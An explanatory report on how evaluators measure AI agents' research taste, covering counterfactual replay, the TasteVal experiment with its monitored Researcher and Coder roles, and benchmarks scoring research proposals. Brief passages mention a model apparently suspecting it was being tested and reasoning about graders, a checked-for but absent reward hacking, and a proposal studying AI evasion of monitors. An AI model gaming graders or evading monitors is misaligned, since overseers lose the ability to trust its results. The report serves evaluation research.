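There is little evidence so far that models' plans suit their own abilities. In the grid above, models solved 4.4% of tasks on average when they followed their own plans and 6.7% when they followed another model's. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compares agents' own plans with a fixed plan that the researchers supplied for retail tasks. A Qwen model did 3.4 points better with its own plan, with an interval from −8.5 to 15.3, and the other models did worse with theirs. The supplied plans may have been better, so neither result rules out that models know their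 own abilities.

A borrowed executor can also end up doing some of the choosing. A capable programmer who receives a badly designed experiment may repair it, suggest a better one or quietly run something else, and the chooser gets the credit. This makes good and bad choosers look more alike than they are. A chooser can also do much of the executor's work by writing very detailed instructions. Evaluators can limit what the two may send each other and check the logs for departures from the instructions. They can also give the executor random choices as a control. If the score hardly falls, the executor is doing much of the choosing.

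### Comparing with the best known choice

Evaluators can avoid using a separate system to execute the choices by having the agent pursue both the leads it chose and the best known choice of leads. Subtracting the agent's score with its own choice from its score with the best known choice estimates how much choosing poorly lowers its score.

*SkillFlow* (2025) contains the numbers for such a comparison, with an automatic search system choosing the skills. Agents solved 9.2% of tasks at the first attempt without skills, 16.4% with the skills that the system found, and 19.5% with the skills known to fit each task. Better choices could therefore have added at most another 3.1 points, and the system had already captured 70% of the available gain. In November 2026, Dong, Wei and colleagues published a design for the same comparison in *SkillBuffBench*, with the agent itself making the choices,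 on research tasks in biology and materials science. They haven't yet reported results.

The choice an experiment treats as correct may not be the best one. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents sometimes fail with the designated skill and get useful help from related ones. An agent can therefore choose differently from the answer key without doing worse.

A more thorough version follows every lead to the end in advance. For the tester with a dozen suspicious services, this would take 96 hours, at eight hours per service. An evaluator could then score any number of choosers in minutes by looking up what their five picks were worth. Tests on written proposals work this way when researchers already know how the proposed experiments turned out.

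Each lead needs several runs, though, because regret depends on the lead's chance of success, which a single run can't show. An agent also gets no credit for thinking of a lead outside the fixed list of twelve. Even if an expert has already followed the twelve leads, a weaker agent needs its own set of runs.

### Replaying a decision

In the remaining design, the agent still does its own execution, and the evaluator examines one decision at a time. The evaluator saves the complete state of a run just before a choice, including the files, the running programs and everything the agent has read. The evaluator then restores that state several times, forces a different option each time, and lets the agent continue normally.

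*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) sets out the procedure for training software agents. Q(s, a) is the average final result after the agent takes option a in situation s and continues as usual. The regret of a choice is the highest Q among the options minus the Q of the option the agent took. Since the same agent finishes every run, Q reflects that agent's strengths and weaknesses. The method can also reveal leads the agent was wrong to drop, because an evaluator can restore the moment when the agent gave up on a lead and make it continue.

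Splicing together old logs can save money, but it assumes that the rest of the run would have gone much as before. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this assumption on software tasks by handing a run from one model to another partway through. The switch changed 61–94% of the later actions. After an early switch, at most 8% of the situations in the old log still matched what happened. Predictions from the logs were also wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real result was a success. The study is strong evidence that runs diverge, but because the models solved at most 3% of the tasks, it is only weak evidence about how often the final result changes.

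Gonuguntla also restored runs without switching models, as a control. Even with settings meant to make output repeatable, one model departed from its earlier path in more than 90% of cases and the other in about half. An evaluator who forces a different choice and sees a different ending therefore needs control runs with the original choice before attributing the change to the decision. The restored state must also be accurate. Gonuguntla's matched the original in 707 of 708 cases, but *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) identifies two earlier replay systems, Causal Agent Replay and REFLECT, that were presented without this measurement.

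An agent may also return to its preferred lead as soon as the forced step ends. The evaluator then has to block that lead for a while and must judge how long. Replaying single decisions also misses choices that matter only in combination. If an attack needs a password from one machine and a weakness on another, forcing either choice alone may make no difference.

### How many runs it takes

All five designs compare averages of noisy results, so detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. In the invented example with X and Y, the 12.5-point effect of choice would be twice its standard error with about 61 independent runs in each of the four cells. To show that execution matters more than choice, a difference of 5 points, the evaluator would need about 800 runs in each of the two mixed cells. Showing that Y's choices help X more than they help Y would take about 1,500 runs in every cell,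 or 6,000 in total.

Published experiments are much smaller. ARIA ran each model three times per world, and Dong and colleagues plan three runs on each of four tasks for every combination of model, scaffold and condition. Using the same tasks in every condition largely cancels differences in difficulty, but the agents' randomness remains. Zhang gives an example in which two versions of an agent each succeed half the time on every task. If an evaluator runs both versions three times per task, the second will appear worse on about 34% of the tasks, and adding more tasks won't lower that percentage.

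## TasteVal: different researchers directing the same programmer

TasteVal, an experiment that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, varies the chooser and keeps the executor the same. The chooser is a Researcher, either a language model or a human expert, who decides which machine-learning experiments to run and reads reports on the results. The executor is a Coder, an AI agent that writes and runs all the code and isn't told whether the Researcher is a model or a human. Since every Researcher directs the same Coder, none gains an advantage by being a better programmer.

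Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, along with 24 human experts, on eight tasks in AI research and development. Each model attempted every task six times, and at least two experts attempted each task. An attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a chip that AI companies use to train models, within 120 hours of clock time. Jaffe and Sherburn have not released the tasks, so future models can't learn them in training, but outsiders also can't judge how closely they resemble real research.

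### What the Researcher has to decide

In a sample task from the paper, the Researcher has to assemble training text for a small language model, using 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool is raw web text, so it contains news articles and forum threads but also cookie notices, spam and nearly empty pages. The training program is fixed apart from a few settings, such as the learning rate. The score is the trained model's average error in predicting cleaner text that it hasn't seen, and all nine languages count equally.

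The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. If each language gets an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, the Researcher has to repeat all the Zulu text between four and five times. It might do better to give Zulu a smaller share, filter out junk, save the cleanest documents for the end of training, or adjust the learning rate. It could also have another language model rate every document, but that would use up chip time that could go to training runs. Each option is a lead, and the Researcher can't explore them all thoroughly in 40 hours.

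In the paper's example, the Researcher begins with equal shares, no filtering and the default settings. It asks for the error in each language and a count of how often each language's text was repeated. This selection is unlikely to win, but it gives the Researcher a baseline for every later idea. An experiment doesn't have to train anything, so the Researcher could also have started by asking for statistics on the pool.

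The Researcher runs one experiment at a time. During a run it can watch the training curves, search the web for relevant papers, plan the next step, or cancel the experiment if the curves look bad. Thinking while the chip is idle doesn't count towards the 40 hours. After each submission the Researcher sees a validation score, measured on one set of held-out data. The final result is the official submission's score on a second, hidden test set. The Researcher chooses which submission is official, and if it doesn't choose, the one with the best validation score is used.

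### Keeping the two roles apart

TasteVal has rules to keep the Coder from repairing bad experiments and the Researcher from doing the Coder's work. The Coder, which is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, must run each experiment exactly as described. If something important is missing from the description, it marks the experiment as failed and explains what it needed to know. It may not run extra experiments, interpret the results or suggest what to do next.

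Two monitors, also running on Opus 4.8, enforce these rules. One reads every experiment description before it reaches the Coder and rejects any that contain code or low-level detail, leave research decisions to the Coder, or would expose the test data. A rejection uses no chip time. The other monitor checks the Coder's reports for test scores and research advice. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the first monitor's decisions with their own on 30 experiments, and all 30 matched, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of several percent.

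Because the Researcher can't look at the Coder's work, a third model, the Liaison, answers factual questions about progress. Human experts used the Liaison much more than models did. Experts asked it questions in all 24 of their runs, with a median of 28 questions per run. Models used it in 69% of their runs, with a median of 4 questions in those runs.

Even with these rules, the results depend partly on the Coder. If Opus 4.8 is bad at implementing an unusual kind of experiment, a Researcher that favours it will score poorly.

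### Two ways to score a Researcher

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the chip time the experts needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the tested Researcher needed. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach some score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn describe such a model as having twice the experimental taste.

The multiplier compares the budgets that the model and the experts needed to reach the best score both achieved. When a model finishes below the experts, this is the model's final score. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a multiplier of 0.07, meaning that the experts needed an estimated 7% of its budget, or just under three hours, to match its final score. When a model finishes above the experts, the comparison uses the experts' best score, and the model gets no credit for improving on that score.

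The performance multiplier compares final results regardless of speed, on a scale where a naive baseline scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Suppose that on the sample task the naive baseline has an error of 4.0, the expert reduces it to 3.5 and the model reduces it to 3.4. The model's performance multiplier is then (4.0 − 3.4) / (4.0 − 3.5), or 1.2.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model, because early improvements come quickly and later ones slowly. OpenAI's o3 achieved 43% of the experts' improvement over the naive baseline, but its compute multiplier is only 0.08 because the experts reached that level early in their runs. Among the strongest models, a slightly better final result can go with a large saving in time. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier of 2.30, which reflects this saving and does not mean that its results were twice as good as an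 expert's, since its performance multiplier is 1.14.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the compute multiplier as their main measure partly because forecasters can use it directly in models of AI progress. But the experts are a useful yardstick only for Researchers near their own level. A very weak model may finish below the first score that any expert recorded. The calculation then uses the time of the experts' first submission, no matter how far below that score the model finished. A very strong model also runs into the ceiling described above.

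To get around this, TasteVal measures each model against whichever of three references is closest to it in release date: GPT-4, the human experts (treated as if they were released alongside Opus 4.8), or Opus 5.0. Models that can be measured against two neighbouring references then link the scales. Suppose such a model has a multiplier of 1.5 against the experts on some task and 0.75 against Opus 5.0. Opus 5.0 must then be about twice as efficient as the experts on that task, so a newer model that scores 1.2 against Opus 5.0 gets 1.2 × 2, or 2.4, on the expert scale.

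The chain also keeps old scores fixed when new models arrive, but it assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score. The ratio varies as much as ninefold between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it separately for each task. Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 5.0, so its 2.30 comes from this chain, not from a direct comparison with the experts.

### How the models compare with the experts

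The table shows the results for the experts and a selection of models.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.55 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.14 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22.4 | 1.25 |
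| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.38 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23.1 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 | 27.7 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44.0 | 0.31 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 22.5 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 84.8 | 0.00 |

Four models have multipliers above 1, but only the interval for Opus 5.5 lies entirely above 1. The other three, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0, may be better or worse than the expert baseline. The figure for Opus 5.5 may also be too high, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate.

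The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. More attempts at the same tasks would narrow the intervals only a little. The errors tend to affect all the models alike, so the order of the models is more reliable than their distance from the experts. The order also hardly changes if every run ends early. With any cut-off from 10 to 40 hours, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 stays between 2.0 and 2.4.

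The expert baseline is demanding because it uses the best expert attempt on each task. The experts' results varied a lot, so a typical expert would score below 1. On the other hand, the monitor rejected 5.6 of the experts' proposals per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions left out something the Coder needed. The experts seem to have got used to the system, since their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten. Rejections used no chip time, and none of the experts ran out of clock time, so the early rejections probably did little harm.

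The models have a much clearer advantage in cost than in the multipliers. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per run, while the experts cost $9,123, most of it presumably salary at $119 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the models might have done even better with a budget closer to the experts'.

GPT-4, at the bottom of the table, reached a multiplier of only 0.03 even though Opus 4.8 did all its programming, so bad code can't explain the low result. Bad choices of experiment explain only part of it, because a Researcher needs some general competence before its taste can show. GPT-4 used tools unreliably over long periods and needed a simpler scaffold, the monitor rejected about 16 of its proposals per run, and it marked an official submission in only 4% of its runs.

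### Different working habits

The transcripts show that the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs. They later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of training), so it often couldn't tell a small improvement from luck.

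This habit can waste hours of work. Suppose a Researcher tries ten changes that have no effect, once each, and keeps the one that scores best. On average, that change will appear to beat the original by about 1.5 times the standard deviation between identical runs. A Researcher who doesn't know how much identical runs vary may spend the next ten hours building on a change that did nothing.

Experts also cancelled more of their experiments, about one in nine, compared with about one in 39 for Fable 5.1 and fewer than one in 150 for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 usually cancelled because of a bug, not because the idea looked poor. It cancelled less often than experts partly because it packed several training runs into each experiment, while experts typically changed one thing at a time. Packing also helps explain why experts proposed about 49 experiments per run and the best models only about 23.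 The models may have tried as many ideas, but they had fewer chances to change course between them.

Fable 5.1 nevertheless did about as well as the best experts, which suggests that these habits barely lowered its score here. One possible reason is that Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks whose scoring has little noise, so skipping a repeat run does less harm than it would in most research. The comparison is also between the strongest expert runs and a single model. It describes what the reviewers saw in the transcripts and doesn't test whether better habits would have raised the model's score.

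Newer models are more persistent. In 43% of its runs, Fable 5.1 found a better submission after the first 30 hours of chip time, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often struggled to get beyond their first working solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings.

At the end of a run, the Researcher also has to pick its best submission as the official one. Jaffe and Sherburn measure this as the gap between the best test score among the run's submissions and the official submission's test score. They call this gap regret, but it is measured with hindsight, since the Researcher never sees test scores. The strongest and weakest models had the smallest gaps. For the weakest, this may only mean that their submissions were all similarly poor.

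### No new inventions from models or experts

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how original the submissions were. They had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. A *tuned* submission follows an existing recipe with different settings. A *composed* submission combines published components in a way nobody has published, and a *modified* one changes the structure of at least one component. An *invented* submission contains a component that doesn't exist in the literature. On the sample task, trying several learning rates would be tuning, while combining a published quality filter with a published method for balancing languages would be composing.

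None of the 540 submissions counted as invented. Fable 5.0 also labelled about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones, and again found no inventions. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from runs above that were composed. No model before GPT-5.6 Sol had more than one modified submission in 30.

Of the experts' submissions, 72% were composed, 20% tuned, 8% modified and none invented, so we can't conclude that models lack an originality that experts have. Combining known methods is probably the sensible strategy for anyone with 40 hours on one chip and a score to improve. The labels show that a Researcher can match the best experts on TasteVal without inventing anything, so a high score is no evidence that a model could invent a new method when one was needed.

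### Checks on the design

The Researcher sees only reports and curves, so a model that normally writes its own code might lose useful information. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone (95% interval 0.38 to 1.80) and 0.84 when it directed the Coder. The ratio of the two is 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so the separation might still have a moderate effect in either direction.

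The agent working alone got about the same score but behaved differently. It did roughly three times as many training runs, scored its work half as often, and was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score. Its model fees were about half as much.

This check covers only one model, which is also the Coder. It provides little evidence about Researchers who program much better or worse than the Coder, or about human experts who are used to running their own code. Some of them might have chosen better experiments if they could have inspected the work in progress.

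Another check removed the score that Researchers normally see. Real research seldom comes with a quick and reliable measure of progress, so Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks without the validation data, the scoring program or any explanation of the scoring method. Both models' multipliers fell by more than half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so these figures understate how the models would compare with experts who couldn't see it.

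Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run, but Opus 5.0 built better ones. It often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and its scores on that part often predicted its scores on the hidden data poorly. Deciding what to measure is an important part of judging leads, but the standard version of TasteVal doesn't test it because that decision is already made for the Researcher.

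Cheating had little influence on the results. Jaffe and Sherburn found no reward hacking, meaning attempts to get a high score by exploiting the test, in any run by the four highest-scoring models in the table. Some models seemed to suspect they were being tested. In about half of the 16 runs the reviewers examined, Fable 5.1 discussed how a grader might judge its work, and when a rule was unclear, it chose the strictest reading. That caution may have made it miss a few promising leads. The reviewers found no remarks about graders in 16 runs by GPT-6 Astra.

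### What TasteVal leaves out

TasteVal's largest omission is the choice of problem. A Researcher on the sample task doesn't have to decide whether nine-language text selection is worth 40 hours of work. In rTaste, by contrast, Kanke explains that agents start from a published paper and choose for themselves what to test.

The tasks are also unusually easy to check. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, and all the work fits on one chip, whereas leading AI companies run many large experiments in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks averaged 7.5 on METR's list of 16 features that make real work messy, compared with about 3.7 for a well-known set of METR's tasks. But they rated their tasks themselves, and they concede that the missing features are among the most important in frontier research.

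TasteVal also doesn't test whether an agent knows when to stop altogether, because the rules require every Researcher to use its whole budget. A Researcher can drop one idea for another, but it can't decide that the remaining ideas aren't worth the chip time. This doesn't distort the compute multiplier, which counts only the time needed to reach the score in question. But an agent could do well on TasteVal and still waste a lot of money in a job where it was free to stop.

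The score for a run combines all the Researcher's judgments. A low multiplier may come from having poor ideas, trying them in a bad order, misreading results or dropping a good lead too soon, and we can't distinguish these causes from the number alone. Jaffe and Sherburn did test one component separately, by asking models to predict the results of experiments before seeing them.

Given these omissions, "taste" may not be the right word for what TasteVal measures. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a forum post about TastyBench, divides research taste into strategic taste (choosing which mountain to climb) and tactical taste (choosing how to climb it). TasteVal tests only tactical taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental taste.

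The case against the word "taste" rests largely on how the models got their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning tuning settings and adapting known methods with moderate difficulty. Many scientists would call that skilled engineering and keep "taste" for the ability to see which question is worth asking before there is any score to improve.

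Readers may assume from TasteVal's name that a model which designs efficient experiments will also choose good problems, but TasteVal contains no evidence about that. Jaffe and Sherburn say that if the unmeasured skills improve more slowly, forecasts of how AI will change research will be too high if they are based on TasteVal's results. One way to test that assumption would be to let the same models and experts choose their own problems, have the same Coder run the experiments, and see whether the ranking stays the same. Judging which problems had been worth choosing could take years.

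## Judging a lead before anyone pursues it

Evaluators can avoid waiting years for results by testing only the first part of triage, which is estimating what a lead is worth. They show a model a description of a lead, ask how good it is, and compare its answer with one they already have. The model doesn't pursue the lead, so poor execution can't lower its score.

The hard part is deciding what the right answer is. Evaluators of research ideas have tried five kinds.

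| What counts as right | When evaluators know it | Covers ideas nobody pursued? | What a high score may reflect instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' preferences | Within hours | Yes | Sharing the experts' blind spots |
| Citations | After a year or more | No | Guessing which topics will be popular |
| The journal that accepted the work | After a year or more | No | Knowing what editors like |
| What researchers published next | After several months | No | Imitating the field |
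| The result of the experiment | When the experiment ends | Only if someone runs it | Familiarity with routine experiments |

### Agreement with expert reviewers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. They started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which questions might have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. The final set had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal would measure whether an AI system gets better at evading its monitors when it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

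Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. In the initial scores, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers other than their discussion partner agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, after discussion and with strong confidence. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 of the roughly 14,000 comparisons the ratings allow. Other researchers agreed with an estimated 77% of the answers. A more usual measure, which counts only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers 50 pairs.

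With this filter, a model only has to recognise a difference that one experienced researcher found obvious. The unfiltered pairs would also require it to make choices on which experts mostly can't agree. A high score on the 92 filtered pairs would therefore not show that a model can settle close calls, which are probably common in real triage. The filter also makes the answer key depend on fewer researchers, because two of the ten supplied 65 of the 92 answers and four supplied none.

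Fable 5 had the best score of 19 models, at 60%, and the others ranged from 41% to 59%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. If all 19 models had guessed at random and independently, the highest score would still have been about 60% on average. Fable 5 may have done more than guess. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions when it could see those questions.

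The newest model in the paper is Opus 5, from July 2026, so the paper has no scores for the three models that lead TasteVal's ranking. Opus 5 (Opus 5.0 in TasteVal) did about as well as the best experts when it directed experiments in TasteVal, but it scored 51% in this paper. Either steering experiments with feedback is quite a separate skill from judging a proposal without feedback, or 92 pairs are too few to detect skill at judging proposals.

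Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions told both researchers and models not to do. The models often did this when both proposals shared a question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points, though only 18 pairs shared a question.

The models also weighted qualities differently from the researchers. When Baig and colleagues asked Fable 5 which proposal was more novel, its answers correlated at 0.36 with the researchers' preferences but only 0.12 with its own. Its preferences correlated much more strongly with its judgments of importance (0.75), but those judgments correlated less strongly with the researchers' preferences (0.23) than its novelty judgments did. So Fable 5 could apparently recognise a quality that the researchers valued, but gave it little weight.

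The comparison also favors the humans, because they had discussed the proposals with a partner and the models had not. With the same filter, agreement on pairs from different questions was 79% after discussion and 59% before it. Fable 5's 69% on such pairs falls between the two, although the sets of pairs are not identical.

Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements between researchers by cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Running the experiment could settle those disagreements. In another 21%, they differed over how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility, which no experiment can settle. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

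Careful readers can judge the same proposal very differently. In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with an earlier scaffold and entered the two they thought best in the real selection for the Fellows Program, without saying that a model had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last.

### Good designs for less interesting questions

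A single score doesn't show whether a proposal is weak in its question or its method. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had graders judge the question and the method separately. Their test, SnyderBench, compares models' proposals for studies of American politics with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist. Nineteen models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, read summaries of 22 of his papers as examples of good taste, and each wrote 15 proposals.

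The graders were language models and PhD candidates in American politics. They saw one proposal by a model and one based on a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They said which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which answer would teach us more about politics.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's in only 9% of comparisons, while almost all models released since January 2026 have outperformed Snyder. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although these states usually differ in many other ways. Newer models look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines whom a policy affects.

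The new models' questions still mostly lose to Snyder's on value. Hall and Myers are unsure how to interpret this, because the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. They suggest that the quality of a question in political science may not be a meaningful target. But if every grader had answered at random, the models would have won about half the time. Their consistent losses imply that at least some graders tend to prefer Snyder's questions, even if they don't agree about particular pairs.

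The result on designs also calls for some caution. Snyder had to find real data and carry out his studies, whereas a model's design only has to convince a reader. Many of his papers are decades old, and methods have improved since. Some of the graders were language models, and *IdeaTaste* cites research in which such graders disagreed with experts about novelty and rated unsound ideas as sound.

### Citations and journals as the answer key

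Citations can replace expert graders. *TastyBench*, by Mahajan and colleagues, ranked 38 papers by citation velocity, measured as citations per month over 15 months. The papers were from early 2024 and covered training language models with reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). A model then read a short description of each paper's core idea and chose between the ideas two at a time. These choices produced a second ranking.

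Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 matched the citation ranking poorly, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. When Gemini was given each paper's full introduction and methods section, the correlation between the rankings rose to 0.525, but those sections often discuss how well the method worked. Even if 0.525 was calculated from all 38 papers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.72. Mahajan and colleagues had no human baseline, and they consider citation velocity a flawed measure.

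Citations measure how many people used or mentioned a paper, which depends on the size of its field as well as its merit. Suppose one field produces 1,000 papers a year and another produces 20. An idea cited by 2% of the papers in the larger field collects 20 citations, while an idea cited by half the papers in the smaller field collects 10, although it did far more for its field. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry that models forecasting a paper's impact may only be matching patterns in author prestige or topic popularity.

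Citation counts also leave out the resources an idea required. An idea that received 200 citations after a year of computation may have been a worse lead than one that received 100 after a week, and the ideal chooser would take this into account.

Other researchers have used citations to train models as well as test them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong and colleagues trained a judge on preferences derived from citations. They then used this judge to reward a second model for generating good ideas, according to *TIGER* (2026). If the judge has learned to recognise popular topics, the second model will learn to propose them.

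Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to judging ideas by citations, which build up over years, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and aren't available to a reviewer deciding whether an idea deserves attention. They score models against journals' decisions to publish instead. With advice from experts in eight social sciences, they sorted journals into four tiers. They reduced each article to a pitch containing only the research question and the theory behind it, and asked models to predict the tier of the journal that published it. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

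In management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members took the same test on 120 pitches. Excluding ties, their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches. Eleven frontier models from March 2026 averaged 31.1%. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached 59.2% after Gong and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers. In the other seven fields, the best fine-tuned models scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology, while frontier models without this training averaged about 32%.

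The pitches evidently contain a lot of information about where the work ended up, and general models don't use it well without examples. The comparison with the editors is less clear, because each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and a majority vote among so few could do little to cancel individual errors. The fine-tuned models had also seen thousands of answers under the researchers' scheme of tiers, and may have learned which topics and phrases top journals favour.

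The fine-tuned models' confidence may be more useful for triage than their average accuracy. They were more confident when they were right, and in every field they were highly accurate on the pitches they were most confident about. A research group could use such a model to decide those cases and spend its time on the rest. But every pitch came from a paper that a journal had accepted, so the models' performance on ideas that led nowhere is unknown.

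### What researchers published next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues asked whether agents choose the same research as people. They gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, then compared the agents' proposals with papers published in those fields between January and August 2026. The study covers six models and more than 90,000 proposals.

A language model summarised each proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged whether the summaries matched under each heading. Each match has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match some other human paper under that heading, so rarer matches count for more. In machine learning systems, the field concerned with running and training models efficiently, 43% of papers match another on motivation and 4% on approach.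 The weights are 1.2 and 4.6, so a shared approach counts nearly four times as much as a shared motivation.

Zhong and colleagues found the human level by comparing the 2026 papers with one another. Human researchers seldom duplicate each other's ideas, so the human score is 11% to 14%, depending on the field. The agents averaged 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. They stayed far below the human level even when they generated up to 17 times as many proposals.

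Agents often found the same problems as the human researchers but rarely the same approaches. One 2026 paper, for example, deals with models made of many "expert" sub-networks, which are slow to fetch from memory. The researchers retrained the part of the model that selects experts so that it would reuse the ones it had just fetched. An agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts it would need next. IdeaTaste counts the agent's approach as a miss, though both ideas might work.

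A low match therefore doesn't necessarily mean the ideas are bad. Llama 4 Scout matched the human papers best of the six models, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the lowest matching scores, but the reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. All six models were well behind the best available when the study came out, so stronger ones might do better.

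Differences in models and scoring may explain why IdeaTaste seems to contradict SnyderBench, where the newest models were better at designing studies than at choosing questions. SnyderBench used stronger models and measured whether a design was convincing, while IdeaTaste measures whether it resembles what someone else did. An agent with a new and better approach would therefore score higher on SnyderBench but lower on IdeaTaste.

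Two other studies compare models' ideas with human research. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) limits each system to five ranked ideas, so the system has to decide which of its ideas are most likely. The test covers 624 episodes in 52 topics, each with a cut-off date after which the system sees no papers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) finds that strong models produce reasonable ideas but draw them from a narrower range than human researchers do.

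Predicting what a field will do next is an odd goal for an agent choosing leads, because pursuing an idea that other groups are about to publish adds little. The most valuable lead may be a good one that everyone else has overlooked, and a test of how well agents predict the field gives no credit for finding it.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Measured results are less affected by fashion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and tested whether language models could tell which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 that was fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs and could look up papers chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Models without this training, including o3, did no better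 than chance.

Human experts were right 48.9% of the time on the language-processing part of the test, compared with 64.4% for the fine-tuned system. The system's accuracy was 63.6% on unpublished ideas, including some that an AI agent had generated. Published pairs may therefore be easier to predict than the leads a researcher faces, and authors choose which comparisons to report.

TasteVal's prediction test uses unpublished experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn drew 1,173 experiments, some proposed by models and some by human experts, from 120 runs on four of their tasks. The tested model reads the task, the description of one experiment, and the earlier experiments in that run with their scores. It then predicts the validation score of the described experiment.

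Because scores on different tasks use different scales, Jaffe and Sherburn divide each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. For example, if the first three scores are 3.90, 3.80 and 3.84, the changes are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. If a model predicts that the score will stay at 3.84 and the actual score is 3.77, the scaled error is 0.07 / 0.07, or 1. Jaffe and Sherburn cap each error at 2 so that a few wild guesses can't dominate the average.

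Always repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608. That is well below 1, partly because of the cap and probably also because scores change less later in a run. Repeating the best score so far does slightly better, at 0.561. Even perfect predictions would have some error, because identical experiments give slightly different results. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated this noise floor at 0.211. The true floor is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out variation in how the Coder might implement the same description.

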